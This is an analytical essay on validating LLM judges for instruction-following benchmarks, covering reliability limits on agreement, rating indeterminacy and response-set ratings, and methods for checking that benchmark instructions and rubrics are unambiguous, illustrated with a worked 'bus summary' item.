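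Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses as in chess. After this step, R² rises to 0.998. Feuer and colleagues consider this stability an illusion, which is partly right. Combining hundreds of verdicts does reduce noise, but it leaves any bias in place, so the ranking can be very stable and still depend on something outside the rubric.

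This test would not detect the problem with the bus item. A judge that answers "no" on length and therefore fails the response has followed its rubric exactly, regardless of which words it counted. R² can be perfect even if every criterion score is based on the wrong reading of the instruction.

### How far reliability limits validity

Defenders of consistency checks can reply that a judge has to be reliable before its scores can mean anything. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first check whether a judge behaves consistently when its prompt contains a typo, extra line breaks or a few synonyms, and compare it with people only if it passes.

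Test theory gives the reply a precise form. Write a judge's score as X = T + E, where T is the average score it would give over endless repetitions and E is random noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the noise is unrelated to an outside standard Y, such as the author's own verdicts, then

correlation(X, Y) = √reliability × correlation(T, Y)

The correlation between a judge's scores and the standard can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. A reliability of 0.49 limits the correlation to 0.70, and a reliability of 0.81 limits it to 0.90. Choi and colleagues require at least 0.7 on a closely related measure, which corresponds to a maximum correlation of about 0.84. When seven judges rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, their reliability was between 0.34 and 0.53, so their correlation with human ratings couldn't have exceeded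 about 0.58 for the least reliable judge and 0.73 for the most reliable.

The formula sets no minimum for the correlation between X and Y. Even with a reliability of 1, the correlation can be zero, because T includes every misreading that the judge repeats. The correlation also depends on whose verdicts serve as Y. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. Both panels' combined ratings were nevertheless reliable.

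Averaging repeated runs can make an unreliable judge more reliable. If one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four runs with independent noise has a reliability of 0.8, which raises the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.89. Whether the scores get any closer to the ceiling depends on T.

In *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), judges checked several responses to the same instruction against a list of constraints, and the responses were ranked by the share of constraints they were judged to meet. Human labels determined the correct order, in which one response counted as better than another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Kendall's tau with the correct order was 0.755 for people who repeated the task and 0.609 for the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro.

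For GLM-4.6, an open model, a majority vote over five runs raised tau from 0.422 to 0.484. Seven runs gave the same result and nine gave 0.480. Voting removed some noise, but the judge kept repeating the remaining errors. Ambiguity probably caused few of them, because Wen and colleagues had removed ambiguous instructions and kept only the comparisons that both human checkers confirmed. The benchmark therefore shows that judges repeat mistakes even on clear items, but it provides little evidence about how they handle ambiguous instructions.

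Making a judge more consistent on unclear items can hide a problem. Shergadwala compares an unstable judge to a canary in a coal mine, because changing verdicts signal that something needs checking. If a judge passes the bus summary in six runs out of ten, an evaluator has a reason to reread the instruction. A majority vote would turn those ten verdicts into a single "yes" and remove that signal, unless the evaluator also kept the split.

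## When more than one verdict is reasonable

Evaluators usually validate a judge by collecting several human verdicts on each response in a sample, taking the most common as the "gold label", and counting how often the judge matches it. This method assumes every response has one right verdict. The 51-word bus summary does not have one, because a careful person could pass or fail it depending on whether they count the opening line.

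A rater can consider more than one verdict on the same response reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), first circulated as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). They apply to judges an idea that Guerdan and colleagues proposed in 2024 for scoring the tested models. They argue that the gold-label method can select the wrong judge, and that collecting more human verdicts of the same kind would not prevent this.

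### One verdict or a set of verdicts

Most validation studies use forced choice, where the rater must pick exactly one verdict. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which includes every verdict the rater considers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues' prompts for the two formats differ mainly in one line: "Select the ONE option that best applies" or "Select ALL options that could reasonably apply".

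On a pass/fail question, a rater may find only pass reasonable, only fail reasonable, or both. A rater who finds both reasonable must still pick one under forced choice, and the data do not show that the other verdict was also acceptable. The evaluator can avoid this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call such a task fully specified.

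Some instructions also push raters towards the expected answer. In one task, raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. Under the forced-choice prompt, they must pick the best category even when uncertain, and the prompt includes a warning that a low estimated accuracy could lead to disqualification. A rater who sees two good answers then has a reason to guess what the other raters will say.

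Suppose ten people grade the bus summary. Three accept only "pass", two accept only "fail", and five accept both but choose "fail" when they have to pick one. An evaluator can combine their ratings in four ways:

| Method | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hard aggregation: the most common forced choice | no | yes |
| Soft aggregation: share of forced choices | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Soft response set: share of raters who accept the verdict | 0.8 | 0.7 |
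| Hard response set: verdicts that at least half the raters accept | yes | yes |

Hard aggregation produces the usual gold label, "fail". Soft aggregation keeps the split between the raters, but the split still looks like a clear majority against the summary, even though eight of the ten would have accepted a pass. The response-set shares add up to more than 1 because a rater can accept both verdicts.

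### Separating real disagreement from error

Ratings can differ because people read the criteria differently, because they make mistakes, or because they resolve the same doubt in different ways when they have to choose. Guerdan and colleagues combine these three sources of variation in one formula:

O_i = F_i(E_i θ_i*)

- i is the response that people are rating.
- θ_i* lists the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they worked carefully. For the bus summary, the shares are 0.3 for "pass" only, 0.2 for "fail" only and 0.5 for both. These shares represent the real differences of reading.
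- E_i is the error matrix. It gives the probability that a rater whose careful answer would be one response set reports another, for example after overlooking a reading.
- F_i is the forced-choice matrix. It gives the probability that a rater with a particular response set picks each single verdict.
- O_i lists the share of raters who end up picking each verdict. An ordinary validation study records only this.

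For the ten raters, F_i looks like this:

| | Accepts only "pass" | Accepts only "fail" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "pass" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks "fail" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody makes a mistake, the share picking "pass" is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the share picking "fail" is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Suppose one of the five people who would accept both overlooks the looser reading and reports only "fail". The reported response sets change to 0.3 ("pass" only), 0.3 ("fail" only) and 0.4 (both), but the forced choices remain 0.3 and 0.7, so the mistake can't be detected from them. If that person had overlooked the stricter reading instead, the forced choices would have been 0.4 and 0.6.

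An evaluator can't work out the response sets from the forced choices alone. A split of 30% to 70% could come from these ten people, or from ten others of whom three accept only "pass" and seven accept only "fail". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, the forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified. With a thousand raters, the evaluator would know the split more precisely but still wouldn't know which kind of group had produced it.

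The model relies on the strong assumption that, for a given response, all raters share the same error rates and resolve doubts with the same probabilities. A teacher used to strict marking might fail the bus summary when in doubt, while a casual user might pass it. Guerdan and colleagues accept that real raters may not be so uniform.

### Two judges compared

Suppose two candidate judges score 100 responses. For 60 of them, only one verdict is reasonable ("pass" for 50 and "fail" for 10), and both judges give that verdict. For the other 40, people consider both verdicts reasonable but pick "fail" when they have to choose. Judge A also rates both as reasonable but picks "pass" when it has to choose. Judge B wrongly rates only "fail" as reasonable.

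| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice on the 40 disputed responses | fail | pass | fail |
| Response set on those 40 | pass, fail | pass, fail | fail |
| Agreement with people's forced choices, all 100 | | 60% | 100% |
| Agreement with people's response sets, all 100 | | 100% | 60% |
| Responses for which "pass" is reasonable | 90 | 90 | 50 |

Standard validation selects judge B, which misinterprets the task, over judge A, which interprets it exactly as people do. Correcting for chance agreement does not change the choice, because kappa is 0.20 for A and 1 for B.

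The mistake can greatly change a benchmark score. If the benchmark passes every response that is acceptable on at least one reasonable reading, people's response sets give a score of 90%, as do judge A's, but judge B's give 50%. If the benchmark instead passes only responses that are acceptable on every reasonable reading, the score should be 50%. Both judges produce that score, so judge A can be used with either rule.

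This advantage depends on asking judge A for response sets. If the evaluator selects A but keeps asking it for single verdicts, A will pass all 40 disputed responses even under the strict rule, and B would have been the better choice. An evaluator who changes how people rate the validation sample should therefore also change the question the judge answers.

Forced choice, the standard method, has a reasonable defence. When everyone who accepts both verdicts picks "fail", they may find the strict reading more natural. Judge A's choice of "pass" would then be a real weakness, and a response set would hide it by treating all accepted verdicts as equal. Forced choice makes sense for an evaluator who wants the most natural reading, but the raters need to know that they should choose on that basis. Otherwise some may do so while others fail anything doubtful.

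If judge A had also picked "fail", both judges would have scored 100%, and forced-choice agreement could not have distinguished them. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, Guerdan and colleagues similarly found that the agreement metrics selected about equally good judges when judges and people tended to resolve doubts in the same direction. Metrics based on a single gold label did badly when judges and people tended to resolve doubts in opposite directions.

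Matching the whole distribution of human verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. In one of their examples, 40% of people accept only the first of two options, 50% accept only the second, and 10% accept both but pick the second. When forced to choose, people therefore split 40 to 60. Judge Z produces the same split, but it accepts only the second option 60% of the time and both options 40% of the time. Judge W accepts the same options as people do, in the same proportions, but picks the first when it accepts both, so it splits 50 to 50.

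A common way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the human share for an option and *q* the judge's. It is 0 when the distributions match. Here it is 0 for Z and about 0.02 for W, so Z looks better. The squared difference between the shares accepting each option gives the opposite result, 0 for W and 0.17 for Z. (Guerdan and colleagues print 0.01 for Z, which doesn't follow from the response sets they give it. The corrected figure makes their point stronger.)

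### What the experiments found

The published study by Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The tasks include deciding whether online comments are toxic, news summaries are relevant and fluent, one sentence follows from another, and a chatbot's reply is understandable. Each model answered forced-choice and response-set versions of the prompts, ten times per example.

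The researchers then took the judge that each agreement metric ranked first and checked how well it did two practical jobs. One was filtering, in which the judge decides which responses to block. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of summaries that are fluent. A benchmark's pass rate is an estimate of this second kind. Its error is

bias = share of responses the judge counts as positive − share people count as positive

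A response counts as positive if the positive verdict appears in at least a share τ of the response sets. The evaluator chooses both τ and the verdict it applies to. At τ = 0.5, the bus summary passes if the evaluator applies τ to "pass", which appears in 0.8 of the sets, but fails if the evaluator applies it to "fail", which appears in 0.7.

Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. The first version of the paper reported up to 34%, for five models on a single toxicity task. The standard forced-choice method sometimes did no harm. On SNLI, one of the sets of sentence pairs, Cohen's kappa selected the judge with the lowest bias. On fluency, however, a forced-choice metric selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

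The judges resolved doubts very differently. Guerdan and colleagues measured the probability, β, that a judge that had picked the negative verdict would include the positive one when allowed to name several. For fluency, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across the judges.

Other studies also suggest that a judge's answer depends on the format of the question. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable. Native speakers did not support the intended answer for 5.5% of the pairs, but a panel of three models choosing between the two sentences flagged only 1.7%. Models that rated each sentence separately caught 38 to 52% of the faulty pairs but also raised more false alarms. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that judges that could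 declare a tie picked a winner between two responses about as often when people's preferences diverged as when people largely agreed, so offering a tie does not guarantee that a judge will use it.

#### Simulated human response sets

The main weakness of the 11-task study is that it has no human response sets. The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated what people would have answered if they could have chosen more than one verdict. They assumed various values of β for people, within the range they had measured for the judges. The experiments therefore show how much the standard method could lose if people behave somewhat like these models. The real loss depends on people's actual β, which nobody has measured for these tasks.

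The size of β matters a good deal. When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, a KL-based comparison of forced choices did nearly as well as the response-set method. The simulation also assumes that a person who picked the negative verdict might have accepted the positive one, but never the reverse. For the toxicity task, the researchers deliberately sampled comments that divided raters, so it probably has more indeterminacy than an ordinary sample would.

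The four tasks based on SummEval have another problem. They use eight ratings per summary, which matches the dataset's three experts plus five crowdworkers. Narayanan found that the experts' average ratings barely predicted the crowdworkers' (correlations of 0.01 to 0.07), although any one crowdworker predicted the others fairly well (about 0.62). The crowdworkers' ratings also did not distinguish between the systems that wrote the summaries. If Guerdan and colleagues pooled the two groups, the crowdworkers could outvote the experts five to three, and some of the apparent indeterminacy would come from mixing two groups that were rating different things.

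### The recommended procedure

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a different approach depending on what the evaluator can still change:

1. Specify the rating task fully if possible, so that raters know what to do when two verdicts seem reasonable.
2. Otherwise, collect response sets from people and judges. Calculate the share that accepts each verdict, and prefer the judge with the smallest mean squared difference from people.
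3. If forced choices already exist, ask for both kinds of rating on a small subset, and use it to estimate how forced choices translate into response sets.
4. If only forced choices are available, compare the full distributions of verdicts instead of the majority labels.

For the third case, Guerdan and colleagues report that about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. That figure is probably optimistic because the method assumes that one translation applies to every response in a task, and the simulated data were built that way. An instruction-following benchmark would violate that assumption. Someone who fails the bus summary for its length may well accept a pass, but someone who fails a summary for having four bullets instead of three almost certainly would not.

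*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* gives inconsistent advice for the fourth case. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The main text favours putting the human distribution first, but a chart caption in the appendix reports that this order performed poorly. The paper's code page recommends a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the same result in either order. It also suggests a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator ranks the judges under several assumed levels of indeterminacy. The sensitivity analysis seems safer, since a judge that ranks first at every level is a good choice whichever level is correct.

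### How far this applies to instruction following

None of the 11 tasks measures instruction following. Toxicity and relevance are matters of degree, but many instructions set requirements that a reader can check, and people seem to agree more about those. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), two people judged whether an AI agent's message had violated a stated constraint and agreed in 89% of 75 cases (kappa 0.75). In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two people judged whether a model had given in to pressure, and their kappa was only 0.395 on 30 cases.

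High agreement does not rule out cases where both verdicts are reasonable. In the two-judge example, people agree perfectly on 40 such responses. The AgentCollabBench annotators gave a single yes or no each time, so their 89% doesn't measure how often they would also have accepted the other answer. *RubricEval*, which does concern instruction following, describes verdicts about it as often subjective and notes that an ambiguous response or rubric can create borderline cases. Its two annotators settled their conflicts by discussion, which produces one label for each case but no record of which cases had two defensible ones.

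Even a small share of disputed responses can change which judge an evaluator selects. Suppose judge A is right on 98% of the clear responses and judge B on 95%, and both treat disputed responses as they did before. B overtakes A in forced-choice agreement once about 3% of the responses are disputed. This case is extreme because A always disagrees with the human choice on disputed responses, but competing judges often have similar scores.

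Long rubrics make the problem worse, because under all-or-nothing scoring one disputed criterion can decide the overall verdict. The 31% figure should not be applied to instruction-following benchmarks, but the mechanism behind it can occur wherever a few criteria are disputed and the judge resolves them differently from people.

### Information or a fault in the question?

When raters differ, some researchers treat the difference as information about the response that a good evaluation should keep, while others treat it as evidence of a badly written question.

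*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) takes the first view. Five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed in only about 25% of cases. Judges matched the most common label much better where people agreed more, and the paper concludes that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult a case is. The ratings from Narayanan's crowdworkers also support this view, since they followed a consistent standard that an evaluator would have missed by discarding them as errors.

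In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people used the same five-level rubric to decide whether a model had corrected an answer, and their kappa was only about 0.5. The paper calls this a property of the rubric, "not of the annotators", and bases its results on a simpler yes/no distinction, for which kappa was 0.68. *Beyond Social Pressure* likewise attributes most disagreement to unclear labels near the boundary, because two people agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the judge. With only 30 shared cases, that comparison is weak evidence that the judge was sound.

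Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the issue more directly. They had 33 graduate students assess pairs of chatbot responses to 720 prompts, with two students per pair. The students scored each response from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better response and said by how much. The two students differed by at least three points on about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. If disagreement came from particular cases, the same cases should have produced it in both formats, but the overlap was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few cases are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends mostly on the task format and the choice of annotators.

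Their data don't fully support this conclusion. With two ratings per case, one careless answer can make a clear case look ambiguous, and such mistakes would rarely affect the same case in more than one format. The overlap would therefore be low even if some cases really were ambiguous in every format. The instruction to rate "quality" was also deliberately vague, which left much of the interpretation to the students. The study does show that an evaluator can't reliably find ambiguous items by counting disagreements in a single format.

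For instruction following, the best argument for blaming the question is that the benchmark's author chose the wording and can change it. If raters split over the bus summary, their disagreement reflects how they read the word "it", not the tested model's ability. On this view, repairing the faulty item is better than keeping the raters' response sets to score it more carefully. Response sets may also tempt raters to accept everything, which would make the ratings less informative.

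Guerdan and colleagues have a good reply. On the code page, they accept that clearer definitions and more context reduce indeterminacy, but argue that some will remain for properties such as helpfulness. Forcing a choice then only hides the doubt. They answer the worry about overgenerous raters with τ, which lets the evaluator set how many raters must accept a verdict before it counts. But changing τ can raise or lower a published score, so the evaluator should fix it before anyone sees the results.

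But an author may need response sets to discover that an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose all ten raters choose "fail" for the bus summary, but half of them would also accept a pass. Forced choice would show perfect agreement, and nobody would rewrite the instruction. Response sets would reveal the double answers, and the author could then reword the limit and ask the raters again. If the double answers disappear, the wording was at fault. If they persist, as they probably would for "make the summary engaging", people have different standards, and a single gold label would misrepresent them.

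Raters can come to agree without resolving the doubt. SummEval's experts rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see each other's first scores. According to Narayanan, their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha. Some may have noticed real mistakes, and others may have deferred to a colleague.

### What response sets cost

Asking a judge for a response set takes no more model calls than asking for one verdict, although an evaluator who wants both needs twice as many. The effort for human raters is less certain. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets may save effort on yes/no questions, because raters no longer have to choose between two acceptable answers. On longer scales, however, raters have to consider every option separately. A five-point scale also has 31 possible response sets, too many to estimate from a handful of ratings, so the researchers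 reduced SummEval's scales to two levels.

Hiring enough raters is the bigger expense. Guerdan and colleagues warn that one to three ratings per response are generally too few to capture indeterminacy, whichever agreement metric the evaluator uses. Validating a judge on 200 responses with seven criteria each takes 1,400 answers from one rater and 7,000 from five. It would cost much less to collect response sets from all five raters only for the criteria that seem open to several readings. If that is one criterion in seven, the five raters give 1,000 answers on it and a single rater gives 1,200 on the other six, for a total of 2,200.

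Clear wording also saves money on ratings. In the simulations, judges selected using one rating per response on a fully specified task were as good as judges selected using three ratings per response on an underspecified task.

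## How to check that an item is clear before it is used

An author can find an ambiguous instruction by paying several people to grade a set of responses to it. Checking the draft is cheaper, but authors tend to miss the ambiguity because they already know what they meant.

### Clarity of the instruction and rubric together

Take one requirement that the rubric grades, such as the word limit. The item is semantically clear on that requirement if

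verdict(y, A) = verdict(y, B)

for every plausible response y, every reasonable reading A of the instruction and every reasonable reading B of the rubric. Two texts that are each clear can still fail this test, as with the 29 IFEval prompts whose checking code also required English.

The tested model and the judge may each receive only one of the two texts, so the author has to find out how people understand each text on its own and then compare the results.

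### The two-expert standard

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, defines a good task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves, and everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. The last condition catches unclear tasks that expert agreement alone would miss. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the grading code required a particular location. Two experts with access to that code would agree that a script saved elsewhere fails, even though the agent could not have known the required location.

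Two experts can also agree because they share an assumption that neither has stated. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam case in which the graders agreed on which citation a candidate had failed to name, but the regulations did not specify which score band such an answer belonged in. On all three contested grades, one examiner read the regulations strictly and the other two read them more generously. An author who consulted only the two generous examiners would have concluded that the rules were clear.

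Two readers are too few to show that an item is clear, even if they don't share a background. If competent readers split evenly between two readings and each notices only one, two readers will agree half the time. Bringing the chance of unanimous agreement below 5% takes six readers, or 14 if the split is 80 to 20 (0.8^14 is about 4%).

Whether experts agree also depends on the response they grade. Three 12-word bullets pass the bus item on every reading and three 60-word bullets fail it on every reading, so experts would agree about both even if they had different limits in mind. They might disagree only about the 51-word response.

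The standard is too strict for some criteria. For example, experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, according to Anthropic's guide. The item's author then has to drop the criterion or allow more than one verdict.

### Checks on a draft item

The author can start by giving the instruction and its context, without the rubric, to people who did not write it, and asking each of them to restate what a response has to do. For the bus item, one person might write "three bullets, with fewer than 50 words in the whole reply", and another "three bullets that together stay under 50 words". The author should ask people to replace every pronoun with a noun and say what each number counts, because a restatement that repeats "keep it under 50 words" doesn't show how the person read it.

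The author then lists the readings and tests for score-relevant ambiguity by looking for a response that separates them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use an equivalent test for programming tasks. A requirement counts as ambiguous only if two plausible interpretations, A and B, give different outputs for some input x:

F_A(x) ≠ F_B(x)

For example, removing "duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 could leave 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In an instruction-following item, the separating response serves the same purpose as the input x. The item's author should give that response to the two experts, because an ordinary response may not reveal the difference between the two readings.

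Anthropic also recommends a reference solution, a correct response that has to pass every grader. Someone who has not seen the rubric should write it, since a person who knows the rubric may meet its hidden requirements without noticing. The solution should also be close to the item's limits. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, found that the instructions for some of its tasks were to reach a stated score, but agents had to exceed that score to pass. A reference solution that exactly reached the stated score would have failed and exposed the error, while one that scored higher would have passed. For the bus item, a useful reference has the seven-word opening line and 42 words of bullets, 49 in total.

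A reference solution that passes shows only that the item can be solved. Other good responses may still fail. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

Someone other than the rubric's writer needs to try answering its questions for a few responses. AdvancedIF has one person write both the prompt and the rubric, which leaves that person's assumptions unchallenged. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how models clarify scientific tasks, had a separate annotator score five trial cases. When the annotator's scores differed from the ones the developers had agreed on, the developers reworded the rubric and kept their own scores. The annotator still marked five cases as ambiguous in the main round, so a short trial doesn't catch every ambiguity.

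A second reader may also find questions that are easy to answer backwards. Han and Kim tested a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Two judges passed a response made up entirely of requests for more information. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response failed, then marked the criterion as met. Wording the question so that "yes" means a pass avoids this error.

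To find hidden demands, the author points to the words in the instruction or context that justify each rubric question. Nothing in the bus instruction justifies "Does it mention the retired drivers?" The MultiChallenge question about nuts passes because the allergy is in the conversation. The author should then check that the rubric covers each requirement in the instruction.

The rubric also has to specify how to combine the answers. For rubrics that compare two responses, Pan and colleagues propose calculating the first response's lead over the second under every weighting the rubric allows. The rubric supports a winner only if the same response leads under every weighting. In their example about getting to campus, neither response does.

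### The repaired bus item

Suppose these checks show that readers disagree about the word limit, and the author decides that it should cover everything. The new instruction is: "Summarise the report in three bullet points and keep your whole reply under 50 words." The judge also receives the report and a new rubric:

1. Does the response have exactly three bullet points?
2. Is the whole response, including any text before or after the bullets, under 50 words?
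3. Does the report support every claim in the bullets?

A response passes if all three answers are "yes". The author can test the change on a few responses that have three accurate bullets:

| Response | Original wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line plus 44 words of bullets (51 in all) | pass or fail | fail |
| Three 30-word bullets, no opening line | pass or fail | fail |
| Bullets totalling exactly 50 words, no opening line | pass or fail | fail |
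| Opening line plus 42 words of bullets (49 in all) | pass | pass |

The checks could not determine which reading the author should choose. If the author had wanted to limit only the bullets, "keep the bullets under 50 words in total" would have been just as clear.

Yang, Hu and colleagues spent over 246 person-hours, or about 11 minutes per requirement, inspecting and revising 1,312 requirements that they had deliberately made ambiguous. At that rate, one person would need nearly 38 hours for a 200-item benchmark, which is a reason to consider giving some of the checking to language models.

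### How well language models detect ambiguity

Models seldom point out an ambiguity when they are simply answering a question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* reports similar behaviour in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which tried to solve ambiguous requests at once and often made wrong assumptions. So when a model answers an item without comment, an author can't infer that the item is clear.

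Models recognise ambiguity better when asked directly whether a question is ambiguous. Most of Su and Cardie's models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions but also labelled many clear ones as ambiguous. GPT-4 correctly labelled about 90% of the clear questions but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

Yang, Hu and colleagues found even more false alarms in programming tasks. Precision, the share of flagged requirements that were really ambiguous, stayed around 50%. If there were as many clear versions as ambiguous ones, as the paired design suggests, a model could reach that figure by flagging everything, and Claude 3.5 nearly did. On one set of tasks with grammatical ambiguities, Claude 3.5 identified the ambiguous words in only 25% of cases. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the researchers had removed input and output examples from the original requirements,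 and those examples can settle what a requirement means.

*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) reports better results from two small open models on 40 instructions. The table applies error rates from both studies to a benchmark of 200 items, 20 of them ambiguous. The false-alarm rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 are calculated from their published precision and recall on one type of ambiguity, again assuming equal numbers of ambiguous and clear items.

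| Model | Ambiguous texts flagged | Clear texts flagged | Items flagged out of 200 | Really ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 20% | 53 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 80% | 40% | 88 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 64% | 131 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 | 97% | 94% | 188 | 19 |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show how much the false-alarm rate matters when few items are ambiguous. With Gemma's error rates, the author could review 53 items instead of 200 and miss three ambiguous ones, but would have to review nearly all 200 with Claude 3.5's. Current models are much more capable and may well do better.

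The form of the question also affects the result. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.956 for both precision and recall at identifying planted ambiguities. But the researchers had put three in each text and asked for exactly three, a number a benchmark author doesn't know in advance. The model therefore did not have to decide whether a text was ambiguous.

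*IF-CRITIC* (2025) prompts a model to grade an instruction's clarity as low, medium or high. "Medium" includes instructions that are ambiguous in parts but whose overall intent is still recognisable. The bus instruction fits that description, so a filter that removed only the "low" group would keep it.

It is probably more useful to ask several models to list the ways an item could be read and, for each pair of readings, to give a response that would get a different verdict under each. The models only have to suggest readings that the item's author missed, because the author can quickly discard a reading that no user would intend or a difference that never changes a verdict. This doesn't replace human readers, since the models can all overlook the same reading.

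### Faults in the rubric

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, provide a checklist of rubric faults called RIFT. They developed it from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some of them from AdvancedIF. These are its nine faults, with invented examples for the bus item:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is the summary clear?" with no explanation of "clear" |
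| Ungrounded verification | "Are the figures right?" when the judge does not have the report |
| Non-atomic criterion | One question covering bullets, length and accuracy |
| Missing criterion | No question about the number of bullets |
| Rigid criterion | "Does every bullet begin with a number?" |
| Redundant criteria | Two questions about the same word limit |
| Hackable criterion | "Does it contain the word 'ridership'?" in place of an accuracy check |
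| Misaligned criterion | "Does it propose a new fare?" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 90% of the score for format and 10% for accuracy |

The question "Is it under 50 words?" fits best under ungrounded verification. That category includes measurements without a stated standard, such as a requirement of "exactly 20 pages" that doesn't specify the page layout.

Aich and colleagues also tested whether measurements of a rubric's content, which they call quality signals, could reveal these faults. They took 60 rubrics written by experts and had a language model or a simple program damage them in known ways. Each of the first eight faults went into half the criteria of all 60 rubrics, giving 480 damaged versions. Another 240 came from introducing the faults into a quarter and three quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics. The main experiment used 17 signals. For one of them, five simulated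 experts vote on whether a criterion is essential:

content validity ratio = (essential votes − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts, so a criterion with four votes out of five has a ratio of (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. The average ratio fell sharply when criteria became hackable, rigid or misaligned. Ambiguity had much smaller effects. For ungrounded verification, the largest change in any signal was about a third of a standard deviation, compared with 2.83 standard deviations for hackable criteria. This is understandable, because a question about the word limit is essential to the bus item whether or not its wording is clear.

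A statistical classifier using all the signals identified the fault correctly in 75.0% of the 480 cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and rubric directly, was right 56.7% of the time on the same cases plus the 60 originals. Aich and colleagues conclude that the signals add information that a judge's intuition lacks. But the comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples. It also used the change in each signal from the undamaged original, which an author with a faulty draft does not have.

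Opus recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so it flagged far too many, much like the models that looked for ambiguous instructions. But some of those rubrics may have had real faults. In 10 of the 48 rubrics whose weights could be assessed, the simulated experts tended to consider the more heavily weighted criteria less essential. Opus also correctly identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification, which is more worrying for the bus item. For ambiguity, RIFT is therefore more useful as a checklist for people than as an automatic test.

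#### Agreement on each criterion

Trial grading can show which criteria need another look. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that sends each criterion to a judge separately and calculates agreement for each one. In the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three research systems against 931 yes/no criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts overall (kappa 0.53), but they disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% of those about lists and depth. A benchmark author could start by rereading the criteria with the most disagreement.

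Breaking accuracy down by label can also reveal a one-sided error. On a set of 100 chatbot conversations with synthetic reference labels, Gemini 3 Flash classified response length correctly 81% of the time. It identified 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. The item's author would then have to find out whether the definition of "too long" was unclear or the judge was applying it badly.

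Autorubric also lets a judge answer "cannot assess" when a response lacks the information that a criterion needs. By default, the software leaves such criteria out of the score. During a trial, the item's author should read these cases before excluding them, because some may result from a badly written question.

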